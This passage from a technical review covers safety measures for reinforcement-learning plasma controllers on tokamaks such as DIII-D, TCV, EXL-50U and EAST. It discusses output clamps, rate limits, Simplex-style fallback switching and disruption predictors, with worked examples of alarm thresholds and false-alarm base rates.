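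In simulation, the same training method had reached an error of 0.27 cm, about a sixth of the error on the machine. On the easier task of holding a simple shape steady, a stricter reward cut the shape error in simulation from 0.35 to 0.18 cm, but the network trained with it had a larger error on TCV, 0.86 cm compared with 0.70 cm. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the real plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. A limit learned in the same simulator could become less reliable under the same conditions, and operators might not notice until the plasma crossed it.

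### Limits on the network's output

An imposed limit works whatever the network has learned. The simplest one comes from scaling the output, as in the EXL-50U height controller. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, used the same method for a controller of plasma current and position, converting each output a, between −1 and 1, to a voltage:

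V = V_min + (1 + a)(V_max − V_min)/2.

Whatever its weights, the network cannot output a value outside the range. The magnetic controller in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* is limited in a similar way. Every 0.25 ms it sends each coil a number between −10 and +10, which sets how much of the supply voltage reaches the coil. In both cases the range matches what the power supplies can deliver. That rules out impossible commands, but engineers who want a safety margin have to choose a narrower range.

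Designers can also withhold an actuator from the network. Guo and colleagues left the coils that stabilise the plasma's height under a conventional PID controller because the network ran too slowly for that control loop. For one set of TCV experiments, in which the network held two separate plasmas at once, Degrave and colleagues disconnected a fast control coil they didn't need, so no command from the network could have driven a current through it.

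A rate limit restricts how much a command may change from one step to the next. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, describe one for a network that commanded 17 coils on HL-3, a tokamak at the Southwestern Institute of Physics in China. The network acts once per millisecond, and no voltage may change by more than 20 V per millisecond. If v is the voltage that the network requests and u_old the previous command, the new command is

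u_new = u_old + clip(v − u_old, −20 V, +20 V),

where "clip" replaces any change beyond 20 V with 20 V in the same direction. If the network asks for 100 V more and keeps asking, the command takes five steps to get there.

It isn't clear whether this limit operated on the real machine. Wu and colleagues include it in the definition of the controller's actions and give hardware integrity as a reason for it. But their account of the experiments doesn't mention a clip between the network and the actuators, only that commands pass through the plasma control system. Training behind a clip does little to discourage large jumps, because the clip removes them before they do any harm. If the machine then lacks the clip, those jumps reach the coils. If only the machine has the clip, the actuators respond more slowly than they did in training. Applying the same clip in both places avoids both problems.

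HL-3 has another electrical limit that the team handled only in training. Its power supplies allow each coil current to cross zero only once. During training, a learned model of the machine predicted the currents, and the network lost a point for each coil whose predicted current crossed zero more than once. A simple clip can't enforce this rule, because a coil current depends on the whole history of voltages and on the plasma. Enforcing it at run time would take software that predicts the current, like the current-limit software that Frattolillo and colleagues tested on TCV.

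The position of a clamp (a fixed minimum and maximum) in the chain of commands also matters. DIII-D's control system adds its shape controller's commands to those of a separate vertical loop that runs 20,000 times a second, and that loop can stay on when a network replaces the shape controller. Two commands that are each within range can add up to one that isn't, so the last clamp has to come after the addition. Even then, the clamp limits only what the control system requests. Guo and colleagues found a significant gap between the voltages their control system requested and those that reached the coils, and they approximated this gap in simulation with a scale factor and an offset.

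### PACMAN's checks from sensor to actuator

PACMAN checks both the inputs and outputs of the learned models on DIII-D. It sits at the top of a hierarchy of control programs, and the programs below it apply their own limits. For example, PACMAN might request a total heating power, which a lower program turns into instructions for individual beams. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes four blocks that pass information in only one direction.

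The input block collects the latest measurements and checks them for errors. For instance, it checks that the program reconstructing the plasma's shape has converged, that temperatures are above zero, and that the data are not too old. It passes error flags to the later blocks and keeps a record so that operators can fix a faulty sensor before the next discharge.

In the model block, each model checks the flags and runs only if its inputs are valid. The models can't exchange data, so developers have to combine any two that depend on each other into a single model. This prevents one model from waiting for another that has stalled, and would later allow them all to run in parallel.

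The controller block turns the models' results into requests for heating, gas or other actions. Controllers are isolated from one another in the same way, and a controller makes no request if any of its inputs has an error.

The output block then compares the requests, and if two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. It clamps the remaining commands to minimum and maximum values for gas-valve voltages, beam power and microwave power, and limits the angles of the microwave mirrors and the currents in the coils that fine-tune the field. Many of these clamps duplicate limits lower in the hierarchy. The developers repeated them so that PACMAN would not rely on another program to stop a bad command.

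A reinforcement-learning controller for heating has used this whole chain. It had to make the plasma's pressure follow a target and create internal transport barriers, layers in the plasma that heat crosses unusually slowly. One network used the profiles of temperature and safety factor to assess the state of the barriers and select one of three other networks. The selected network set the power of the microwaves, of the neutral beams aimed at the centre and of those aimed off-centre. PACMAN converted the two beam powers into settings for individual beams and applied its fixed limits. Within those limits, the networks had full control of the heating, which they updated every 50 ms, and they took only 0.8 ms to run.

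Another PACMAN controller uses a network only as a detector. The network estimates the strength of Alfvén eigenmodes, which are plasma waves driven by fast particles, and a simple formula adjusts the beam power in proportion to the difference between this estimate and a target. The software limits both the beam power and its rate of change, which restricts how far and how fast a false detection can push the power in the wrong direction.

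Fixed limits are especially useful when the networks change often. PACMAN's first model took months to install, but the second took a couple of days. Andy Rothstein, who co-led the work, told gHale that the team could retrain a model and install the new version a week later. Researchers can also load new weights for the Alfvén detector during an experiment. Each new network could lose a limit that the old one had learned, but the clamps stay the same. Users still have to set the clamps' minimums and maximums, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), and a clamp with the wrong value gives no protection.

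### When doing nothing is dangerous

PACMAN usually sends no command when it encounters bad data or a conflict. The plasma keeps changing in the meantime, and the actuators must hold their last setting, follow a preset schedule or switch off. PACMAN's developers concede that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest future versions could start a controlled shutdown instead.

One discharge on HL-3 tested the first option. Wu and colleagues ended the network's control after 100 ms and deliberately held all the coil voltages at their last values for 30 ms. The plasma's current and shape began to oscillate, but the plasma did not disrupt. The constant voltages would have satisfied any rate limit.

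How long a plasma can go without a command depends on what the controller controls. Nuclear News gives PACMAN's typical cycle as about 20 ms, and missing one heating update delays a correction but does not necessarily end the plasma. But if nothing stopped it, a vertical error at DIII-D's growth rates would grow by a factor of 7 to 3,000 in that time. PACMAN's developers call it unsuitable for controlling vertical displacement events, and its checks cannot protect against them either.

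A controller can adapt to some faults instead of withholding commands. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) presents ECHO, a learned controller for the machine's microwave sources. If one source fails during a discharge, ECHO changes the power and aim of the others to keep heating the same parts of the plasma. The command limits must also hold for this new combination of sources.

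### How permitted commands add up to a violation

Clamps limit the size of each command, and rate limits restrict how much it can differ from the last one. Many designs use both. For example, a simulated benchmark in *Praxist* (2026) enforces hard limits on the size and rate of change of 12 coil voltages every 0.5 ms. But a series of commands that satisfies both limits can still cause the loss of the plasma.

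Suppose that in the vertical model from the previous section, the plasma's growth rate is 100 per second, at the low end of DIII-D's range, and the controller acts every millisecond. A clamp limits the network to 20% of full voltage, and a rate limit lets the voltage change by at most 5% of full voltage per step. The plasma starts exactly on target, but a faulty sensor makes it appear too low, so the network pushes it upward as hard as the limits allow. The table gives the plasma's height as a percentage of R, the distance beyond which even a full correction can't bring the plasma back.

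| Commands sent | Latest command (% of full voltage) | Height (% of R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 27 |
| 15 | 20 | 58 |
| 19 | 20 | 96 |
| 20 | 20 | 108 |

All twenty commands are within the limits, but the twentieth takes the plasma into a state from which it cannot recover. That command is identical to the sixteen before it, so the clamp accepts it too.

Tightening the clamp delays the plasma only modestly. If the network may use a fraction f of the full voltage and pushes the plasma toward R with all of it from the start, the plasma reaches R after a time of ln[(1 + f)/f]/g, where g is the growth rate. That is 18 ms for a clamp at 20%, 30 ms at 5% and 46 ms at 1%. A tighter clamp also weakens normal control, because the network can correct only errors smaller than fR. With a 1% clamp, it would lose control of a plasma just 1% of the way to R.

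*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* reports a milder problem, in which one network kept the centre of the plasma on target but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The heating was stronger than in the training discharge, and the network set the total coil current 15% too low for it, so the plasma expanded. The network could only issue commands within the allowed range, so a clamp on them would not have caught the problem. Networks trained with a revised method later kept the shape within 1.5 cm of its target.

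Catching this requires a check that takes account of where the plasma is. A barrier function does so by tightening the permitted commands near the boundary. But such a check relies on sensors, and in the worked example a faulty sensor caused the problem. A fixed clamp needs no measurement of the plasma, so a false reading can't loosen it. That is a good reason to keep the clamp even when a more sophisticated filter is running, and to have the filter use a different sensor from the network's.

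The rate limit can also hinder a fallback controller. In the example, a fallback with accurate measurements and the full voltage could still save the plasma after the nineteenth command if it could reverse the voltage at once. If it had to obey the network's rate limit, it would need 24 steps to reach full reverse voltage, so it would have to take over by the tenth command, and the plasma would still drift to 93% of R before turning back. Where the hardware can tolerate it, the rate limit should therefore apply to the learned controller but not to the fallback.

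## Handing control to the learned controller and taking it back

A fallback controller can save the plasma only if it takes over while the plasma is still recoverable. In tokamak experiments with learned magnetic controllers, a conventional controller usually forms the plasma, then the network takes over until the conventional controller resumes or the discharge ends. Experimenters have mostly made these changes at preset times. In the 1990s, software engineers designed a way to take control back when something goes wrong, but the fusion experiments use only part of that design.

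### Taking over

On TCV, DIII-D, EXL-50U and EAST (a superconducting tokamak in Hefei), a conventional controller controlled the plasma before the learned one took over. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* that most learned controllers start with a plasma already in its target configuration. According to Guo and colleagues, the control system on EXL-50U has two parallel paths, one for the PID controller with its preprogrammed waveforms and one for the network.

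The learned controller usually took over at a preset time, such as 0.55 s into the discharge for the height controller on EXL-50U and 3 s on EAST. This works as long as the plasma at that moment resembles those the network was trained on. For DIII-D, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, assumed that the network would take over during the steady part of the discharge, with the plasma already close to its target shape. They started the training runs from plasma states recorded on the machine, 119 for one network and 2,230 for the later ones, and stopped any run in which the shape strayed more than 16 cm from its target.

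Each network also works with only one wiring arrangement. On DIII-D, a patch panel determines which coils are active and which way their currents flow. Operators can check the panel before the discharge, but the plasma's shape has to be checked when the network takes over. A stricter rule would leave the conventional controller in control if the measurements fell outside the training range.

Operators could also refuse targets that the network is unlikely to reach. Adishchev and colleagues tested a network on 1,024 targets in a simulation of EAST. It took over a small plasma soon after its formation, and had to raise the current and form two X-points. It still held that configuration at the end of 58% of the runs, but of only 28% when the target current was above 300,000 amperes. The team found that the network would probably form the X-points if

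a > 0.204I − 37.8,

where a is the target half-width of the plasma in centimetres and I is the target current in thousands of amperes. At 300,000 amperes, for example, the half-width should be more than about 23.5 cm. The team suspects that many of the failed targets were physically unreachable without extra heating, in which case a different controller would fail as well.

### Matching commands at the switch

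Two good controllers can request different voltages for the same plasma, so switching abruptly between them can disturb it. Xing and colleagues saw such a disturbance on EXL-50U when they gave a conventional model-based controller control of the plasma's height. The height fluctuated at first, then settled around its target.

One remedy is to blend the commands. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a network on TCV that supplies reference values for the magnet control rather than direct voltages. In one discharge, the software began the handover at 0.175 s and moved from the preprogrammed reference to the network's over 25 ms:

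r = (1 − s)r_old + s r_new,

where s rises steadily from 0 to 1.

One way to hand over control is to let the new controller run for a while before it has any power over the plant. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe such a procedure in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. It is part of Simplex, a design for replacing control software while a plant is running. The new controller receives live measurements and computes commands, which the system monitors but doesn't use. Once those commands have settled, the system turns off the old controller's output and turns on the new one's. If the switch fails, the system can go back to the old controller.

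The conventional controller also needs preparation before it resumes. While the network is controlling the plant, a PID controller's running sum of past errors can grow to a value unrelated to its own performance. The PID controller on EXL-50U computes each voltage as a correction to the previous one, so it can resume without a jump if the software supplies the last voltage that the network sent.

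When the network is driving the plasma towards the wall, the fallback should apply its own command at once instead of blending in gradually. In the vertical model from the earlier sections, suppose the network pushes outward at full voltage while the software blends steadily to a fallback that pushes inward at full voltage. The net push stays outward until halfway through the blend. Even a plasma that starts on target escapes if the blend takes longer than about 1.6/g, where g is the growth rate. At 100 per second, the low end of DIII-D's range, that limit is 16 ms, so a 25 ms blend would lose the plasma.

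### The Simplex architecture

Sha and colleagues, then at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, wanted to help factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could be disastrous. The usual protection was to run identical programs on several computers and take a majority vote, but identical programs share the same design errors. Voting also obstructs upgrades, because new software on a minority of the computers is always outvoted, and a bug in new software on a majority can bring down the whole system.

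Simplex pairs a complex controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple one that engineers trust. The two need not give the same commands as long as both meet the plant's basic requirements, much as an oxygen mask can replace a pressurised cabin for a short time. As Crenshaw (2008) describes it, the method in Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* switches between a "high-performance" and a "high-assurance" control subsystem. The switch depends on how the plant behaves under the complex controller, so the method suits neural networks well because nobody has to understand their internal workings.

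The 1995 report divides the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. In a tokamak, the hazardous states include some from which no controller can return the plasma to an operational state. The switch therefore has to act well before a mishap, while the fallback controller can still recover the plasma. The set of states from which it can do so may be smaller than the theoretical maximum, because a PID controller doesn't always use the power supply's full output.

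Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the rule for switching. The system may execute a command even if nobody can prove it correct, provided the resulting state will still be within the stability margin. It must reject any command that might take it outside that margin. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. Under its normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the backup can handle.

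Simplex replaces the network with another controller, whereas the safety filters described earlier change individual commands and leave the network in control. A filter can therefore preserve more of the network's performance, but replacing the network is safer if it has stopped working altogether.

The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the switch, and the simple controller always runs on time. In the 1995 design, a trusted safety unit can handle all communication with the complex controller and take priority for processor time. The designers demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. They invited the audience to put bugs into the control software, and the system kept the pendulum under control.

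The simple fallback controller must also work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. This is difficult on tokamaks because the network and the fallback often share sensors. On DIII-D, both the network and the standard shape controller rely on magnetic probes and flux loops, so a faulty probe could mislead both. A failed power supply could also shrink the set of states from which the fallback can recover the plasma.

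### How early the switch must act

Sha and colleagues studied a version with three computers, in which one controls the plant and the other two monitor it. They proved that if a violation becomes detectable at time t, the group removes the faulty controller by t + 2T_max, where T_max is the longest sampling period in the group.

The vertical model shows what this delay would cost in a tokamak. Let T be the time from the last safe reading to the fallback's first command, and let the network use at most a fraction f of the full voltage. In the worst case it pushes outward that hard for the whole time. A fallback with the full voltage can then save the plasma only if its distance x from the target at the last safe reading satisfies

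|x| < R[(1 + f) exp(−gT) − f],

where R is the edge of the recoverable set. The table applies this to a delay of two control cycles, using the growth rates given earlier.

| Plasma | Delay | Latest switching point, network at full voltage | Latest switching point, network limited to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D, growth rate 100 per second | 0.5 ms | 0.90R | 0.94R |
| DIII-D, growth rate 400 per second | 0.5 ms | 0.64R | 0.78R |
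| TCV, growth rate 1,400 per second | 0.2 ms | 0.51R | 0.71R |

For the fastest-growing TCV plasma, the switch to the fallback controller would have to happen when the plasma was only halfway to the edge of the recoverable set, unless the network's commands were limited. Slow coils and noisy sensors would require switching even earlier. Engineers also have to decide when the network may resume control. If it did so as soon as the plasma crossed back over the switching line, the two controllers could alternate rapidly. It is safer to wait until the error is much smaller or to keep the fallback in control for the rest of the discharge.

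### Late takeovers on DIII-D

DIII-D's control system lets a network override the standard shape controller partway through a discharge. Subbotin and colleagues tested their network in the last part of discharges so that they would not affect other research programmes. Every 250 microseconds, the network turned sensor readings directly into commands for 18 shaping coils, skipping the standard controller's step of first computing the plasma's edge. The fast vertical loop, which runs 20,000 times a second, could stay on to support the network.

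In the first test, the team left the fast vertical loop on. In the next discharge, it extended the network's time in control from 0.5 to 3 seconds, although no training run had lasted more than 1 second. It also switched off the loop 3 seconds into the discharge, 1 second after the handover, according to the team's conference paper, *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*. Control stayed just as good until the discharge ended. The network was fast enough because an uncorrected vertical error on DIII-D grows by only about 3 to 11% in 250 microseconds.

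Removing support in stages fits the Simplex approach, in which engineers can relax run-time checks as they gain confidence in a new component. But this was one discharge, and the team describes no rule for turning the vertical loop back on if the plasma started to drift.

In the discharge described in the previous section, the plasma's outer edge drifted towards the wall under stronger heating while its centre stayed on target, and the network kept control to the end. A trigger based only on the centre would have missed the drift, but a limit on the gap to the wall could have caught it. The standard controller, which explicitly tracks the edge, might then have corrected the shape.

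Another network worked despite a larger change in heating. The team had trained it on a plasma with ordinary confinement and only brief 2 MW pulses of beam heating, but it controlled a high-confinement plasma under 7.5 MW of continuous heating. Its errors were larger than usual until the beams switched off.

Subbotin and colleagues then trained new networks with a wider range of plasma pressures and measured their errors in 11 discharges with the same target shape. The figures below are typical errors, except for the edge figure, which is an upper bound that held in most cases for one of the two new networks.

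| Quantity | Error (cm) |
|---|---|
| Centre of the plasma, horizontal | 0.25 |
| Centre of the plasma, vertical | 0.5 |
| Edge, averaged around the plasma | below 1.2 |
| X-point, horizontal | 0.4 |
| X-point, vertical | 4 |

The error in the X-point's vertical position was much larger because that position depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which the training did not control. The team scored only the last 100 ms of each network's time in control so that transients would not affect the result. The figures therefore don't show how much the handover disturbed the plasma, or how far the plasma strayed earlier in the test.

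### Fixed windows on EXL-50U

The height controller on EXL-50U ran in more than ten discharges, and in each it had control only during a time window chosen in advance. In the discharge that Xing and colleagues show in detail, the network took over at 550 ms and the ordinary control path resumed at 750 ms.

The average errors of 1 to 5 mm given earlier for seven discharges cover only the first 100 ms after takeover, from 550 to 650 ms. The team compared them with the PID controller's errors from 450 to 550 ms in the same discharges. The two periods are fairly comparable because the plasma current and shape changed little between them, but the controllers still ran at different points in the discharge.

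After 650 ms in the detailed example, the plasma current began to ramp down and the plasma no longer behaved like the model used in training. Its height drifted from the target and the oscillations grew, but the network stayed in command for another 100 ms because its window had not ended. The PID controller then took over a plasma that was already moving, and large vertical movements followed. Xing and colleagues don't count these movements against the network because they came after its window. For a Simplex switch, though, the main concern is the state of the plasma when the fallback takes over. A trigger based on the growing oscillation could have returned control earlier.

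In the separate EXL-50U experiment on plasma current and position, Guo and colleagues report smooth handovers from the PID controller and up to 650 ms of learned control. The PID controller kept control of the fast vertical coils, so the plasma never depended on the network alone for vertical stability.

### A forced stop on EAST

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, by Wang and Wang, describes a discharge on EAST in which a PID controller held the plasma for 3 seconds before a network took over control of its shape and current. The network quickly reduced the large initial errors. After 2.06 seconds, the measured current in one coil exceeded its limit of 12,500 amperes, and the machine's protection system ended the discharge without the fallback taking over.

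The researchers had not foreseen this overcurrent in training. They changed how the software scaled and filtered the network's inputs. A later discharge lasted until the plasma current fell to about 75,000 amperes, when another coil exceeded its limit. With a further variant, the network completed a full discharge. The changes made control less accurate, and the magnetic field error at the X-point was about 3.5 times as large in the complete discharge as in the first. Wang and Wang call the solution provisional.

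The protection system kept the coil from overheating or overloading its supports. A lower threshold could have returned control to the PID controller before the protection system acted, while the coil still had some current in reserve. Whether that would have saved the discharge depends on how quickly the PID controller could have reduced the coil current without losing the plasma.

### No predictor has yet removed a learned magnetic controller

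A return of control is scheduled if its time is fixed before the discharge, and triggered if it happens when a measurement or prediction crosses a threshold. No published experiment appears to have let a disruption predictor automatically take control from a learned magnetic controller. As of October 2026, Adishchev and colleagues list five tokamaks that have run learned magnetic controllers, and the table gives an example from each.

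| Tokamak and test | How learned control ended | Kind of ending |
|---|---|---|
| TCV, main test sequence | The network lowered the plasma current for shutdown | Planned shutdown |
| HL-3, hold test | After 100 ms, the system held the voltages constant for 30 ms | Scheduled |
| DIII-D, 3-second test | The discharge ended | No return |
| EXL-50U, height control | The ordinary control path resumed at 750 ms | Scheduled return |
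| EAST, first test | A coil current crossed its limit | Triggered stop |

Subbotin and colleagues suggest that future power plants treat the range of conditions used to train the controller as normal operation, and activate machine protection whenever the plasma leaves that range. This is closer to an automatic trigger for taking back control. They have not tested it on DIII-D, and it doesn't involve a disruption predictor.

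Some of the necessary equipment already exists. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) describes a predictor on the same machine as the learned height controller, but its alarm triggers mitigation rather than a change of controller. The paper also describes a predictor on J-TEXT, a tokamak in Wuhan, that closes a gas valve when it expects the density to cause a disruption, with an average warning of about 40 ms. Connecting such an alarm to a controller switch would be a modest software change, but showing that the switch makes the plasma safer would be harder.

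Changing controllers helps only if the current controller is causing the problem or the fallback can handle it better. In the 251 EXL-50U discharges that Xing and colleagues surveyed, radiation caused 13% of the disruptions, and locked modes (magnetic disturbances that have stopped rotating) caused 5%. A different height controller would probably not have prevented those. A switch looks more useful for vertical displacement events, which caused most of the disruptions, but the PID controller that would take over was the machine's standard controller when the team collected those figures. Engineers would need to establish which plasma states the PID controller can recover from before a predictor could safely switch to it.

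## Predicting disruptions and choosing when to raise the alarm

A disruption predictor is useful only if its alarms come early enough for a response and are rare enough in healthy plasmas that operators keep it switched on. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more disruptions, and catches them earlier, but also causes more false alarms. False alarms matter more on a machine that rarely disrupts, so a predictor that works well on a research tokamak could be nearly useless in a power plant.

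### From sensor readings to an alarm

*A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus*, published in August 2026, describes a working system step by step. Every millisecond, a computer takes the latest 20 ms of eight signals: the plasma current and its target, the current in the toroidal field coils, the density, the plasma's vertical and horizontal position, and the radiation from its core and lower edge. A neural network uses these to estimate the probability of a disruption. If the estimate exceeds a preset threshold, the control system can trigger a burst of gas to soften the disruption.

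The team trained and validated the network on overlapping 20 ms slices of 802 earlier discharges. Of these slices, 13,078 came from the 537 discharges that disrupted and 48,146 from the 265 that did not. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a penalty, commonly cross-entropy, which is −log p for a slice labelled disruptive and −log(1 − p) for any other, where p is the network's output. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a slice just before a disruption, an output of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6, while an output of 0.5 gives only 0.7.

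The chain from sensor to command took less than 1 ms in all but 3 of 10,000 measurements. It ran more slowly for about the first 200 ms after start-up, so the software has to warm up before the discharge. For speed, the network takes its signals from the fast data link, which did not yet carry the edge safety factor or measurements of locked modes, both familiar warning signs.

The team tested the system on 160 later discharges. An alarm counted as correct only if it came at least 15 ms before the disruption, enough time for the gas injection to respond.

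| Outcome of discharge | Correct alarm or false alarm | No timely alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted | 42 | 9 |
| Did not disrupt | 18 | 91 |

The predictor caught 42 of 51 disruptions in time, a detection rate of 82%. It also raised alarms in 18 of 109 healthy discharges, a false alarm rate of 17%. After an alarm, operators need to know the share of alarms that are true, which here was 42 of 60, or 70%. Unlike the other two rates, this share depends directly on how many discharges disrupt.

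### Physical thresholds and the first learned predictors

Early systems at JET and at ASDEX Upgrade, a German tokamak, compared individual measurements with fixed limits. The system ended the discharge or injected gas if a locked mode grew too large, if the plasma radiated too much power, or if its density came too close to the Greenwald limit. These checks don't need a database of past disruptions, and an operator can see at once what set off the alarm. But each check covers only one route to a disruption, and its limit may be wrong when several mild problems occur together.

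A physical indicator can still work well when engineers understand the cause of a disruption. *Development and experimental qualification of novel disruption prevention techniques on DIII-D* describes a controller that estimates the growth rate of the vertical instability in real time and changes the plasma's shape only when the estimate nears a safety limit. With its first settings, the controller prevented vertical displacement events at average growth rates of up to 800 per second.

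Learned predictors combine many signals. JET's Advanced Predictor Of DISruptions (APODIS) used several layers of support vector machines, which learn boundaries between disruptive and normal examples. It ran online after JET installed a metal wall like the one then planned for ITER. The EXL-50U team says it showed that machine learning could achieve a high detection rate with few false alarms in real operation.

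Researchers at the DIII-D tokamak added a random forest to the plasma control system to predict disruptions. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which classifies the plasma state through a series of tests on the measurements. The predictor gave several hundred milliseconds of warning across more than 900 discharges. Operators can also see which measurements contributed most to a prediction, which helps them judge whether an alarm makes physical sense.

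J-TEXT's density predictor is a hybrid neural network that gives an average warning of about 40 ms. Because it covers only one cause of disruptions, the response can be simple. EAST has a random forest predictor for the same kind of disruption, which ran in the background of other experiments before it was used in dedicated control tests. KSTAR, the South Korean superconducting tokamak, has since operated with a real-time predictor linked to mitigation in plasmas carrying about a million amperes.

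### What the model should learn to predict

Disruption predictors can be trained on several kinds of label. The simplest classifier in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) uses one label for each whole discharge, disruptive or normal. This trains the network to raise its output even in the first moments of a discharge that disrupts much later. On DIII-D and EAST, the classifier's successful alarms typically came more than a second before the disruption, but similar early rises in healthy discharges caused false alarms.

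A fixed-horizon classifier instead learns whether a disruption will happen within a chosen time, such as 40 ms. That time can be matched to how long the response takes, but the label jumps from 0 to 1 when nothing abrupt happens in the plasma. No single horizon suits every cause, because signs of a locked mode may appear tens of milliseconds before a disruption, while impurities can build up over hundreds of milliseconds.

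Survival models, which statisticians developed for questions such as how long patients live, estimate the remaining time. Let S(τ) be the probability that the plasma lasts at least another time τ without disrupting. The risk of a disruption within a horizon H is then

1 − S(H).

One model can therefore give the risk for both a 15 ms response and a 300 ms one. It also treats a discharge that ended safely after three seconds as evidence only that no disruption occurred in that time.

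Koshizuka and Yaguchi compared these approaches with a fixed-horizon method whose label changes gradually. In its DIII-D version, the label is 1 when the disruption is less than 40 ms away and falls smoothly to 0.27 at 80 ms and 0 at 120 ms. They used past discharges from DIII-D, EAST and Alcator C-Mod (a former tokamak at MIT), with nine plasma measurements common to all three. They set each threshold on separate validation discharges, aiming for false alarms in about 1% of healthy ones. The table gives the share of disruptions that each model detected at least 40 ms ahead, averaged over three training runs. The 40 ms deadline comes from the minimum time ITER's mitigation system needs to act.

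| Model | C-Mod | DIII-D | EAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-discharge classifier | 9% | 8% | 29% |
| Survival model (Cox type) | 13% | 14% | 33% |
| Random forest, fixed horizon | 29% | 27% | 22% |
| Neural network, softened label | 23% | 41% | 76% |

The false alarm rates on the test discharges varied, so small differences between models mean little. But even the best model missed more than half of the disruptions on C-Mod and DIII-D. The softened-label network was also inconsistent across training runs. On DIII-D, three training runs that differed only in their random seed scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61 out of 1 on a measure that combines the network's detection rate with the share of its alarms that were correct.

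The networks ranked discharges by risk much more consistently than this, so part of the problem is choosing the threshold. DIII-D's calibration set contained 664 healthy discharges, and a 1% false alarm rate means alarms in only six or seven of them, so a few unusual discharges can move the threshold a long way. A lower target rate would leave even fewer cases to calibrate on.

The best model also changed with the warning time. At 300 ms, the Cox survival model ranked discharges better than the softened-label network, scoring 0.50 against 0.32 on DIII-D and 0.77 against 0.40 on EAST (1 is perfect). The chosen softened labels were zero 300 ms before a disruption, the same as for a discharge that never disrupts, so the network was not trained to tell the two apart. A facility that wants both a last-moment mitigation trigger and a long warning for gentler action may need two models.

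### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but delays true ones, because the predicted risk usually climbs as a disruption approaches. Some true alarms then miss the deadline. Requiring several high readings in a row has a similar effect. On EXL-50U, waiting for five more readings would filter out brief sensor glitches but use 5 ms, a third of the time allowed for mitigation.

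Waiting can also improve the prediction, which makes the choice especially difficult in short discharges. A discharge on ADITYA, a tokamak in Gandhinagar, India, lasts only about 120 ms. In *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to predict disruptions from only the first 20 to 50 ms. Their random forest did best with 35 or 40 ms of data, reaching an AUC of 0.87.

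The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen disruptive discharge receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers often quote the AUC because it doesn't depend on the threshold. That can also make an alarm look better than it is, because much of the area that the AUC measures lies at false alarm rates that no operator would accept. The softened-label network on DIII-D, for example, had an AUC of 0.935 but caught only 41% of disruptions at its strict threshold.

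The costs of the response should decide the threshold. Suppose a response costs C whether or not a disruption was coming, and prevents damage that costs D if one was. With an estimated disruption probability p, the response is worthwhile when

pD > C, or p > C/D.

If stopping a discharge early loses one discharge and an unmitigated disruption does damage equivalent to losing 50, the system should raise the alarm when the risk of disruption reaches 2%. A response that prevents only half the damage is worthwhile only once the risk reaches 4%. Responses that lose less justify lower thresholds, so one predictor can reasonably have several. These thresholds work only if the predictor's output is a real probability of disruption, and a network's output often isn't.

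### Why most alarms are false when disruptions are rare

Let d be the detection rate, f the false alarm rate per discharge and b the base rate, the share of discharges that would disrupt. The share of alarms that are true is

db/[db + f(1 − b)].

The table applies this to 100,000 discharges with a predictor that catches 95% of disruptions and raises false alarms in 5% of healthy discharges. The first two base rates come from Xing and colleagues, who report 38% in their EXL-50U survey and a JET rate that fell from about 15% to below 4% as operation improved. The 1% figure is the limit for ITER at full power given in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The last row is hypothetical.

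| Base rate | Disruptions | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 38,000 | 36,100 | 3,100 | 92% |
| 4% | 4,000 | 3,800 | 4,800 | 44% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The predictor is equally good in every row, but at a disruption rate of 0.1%, operators who ended the discharge at each alarm would end about 53 healthy discharges for every disruption they caught. For half the alarms to be true at that rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1%. Having 53 false alarms for each disruption caught could still be acceptable if the response to an alarm were minor, but probably not if it were a forced shutdown in a plant that has to sell electricity.

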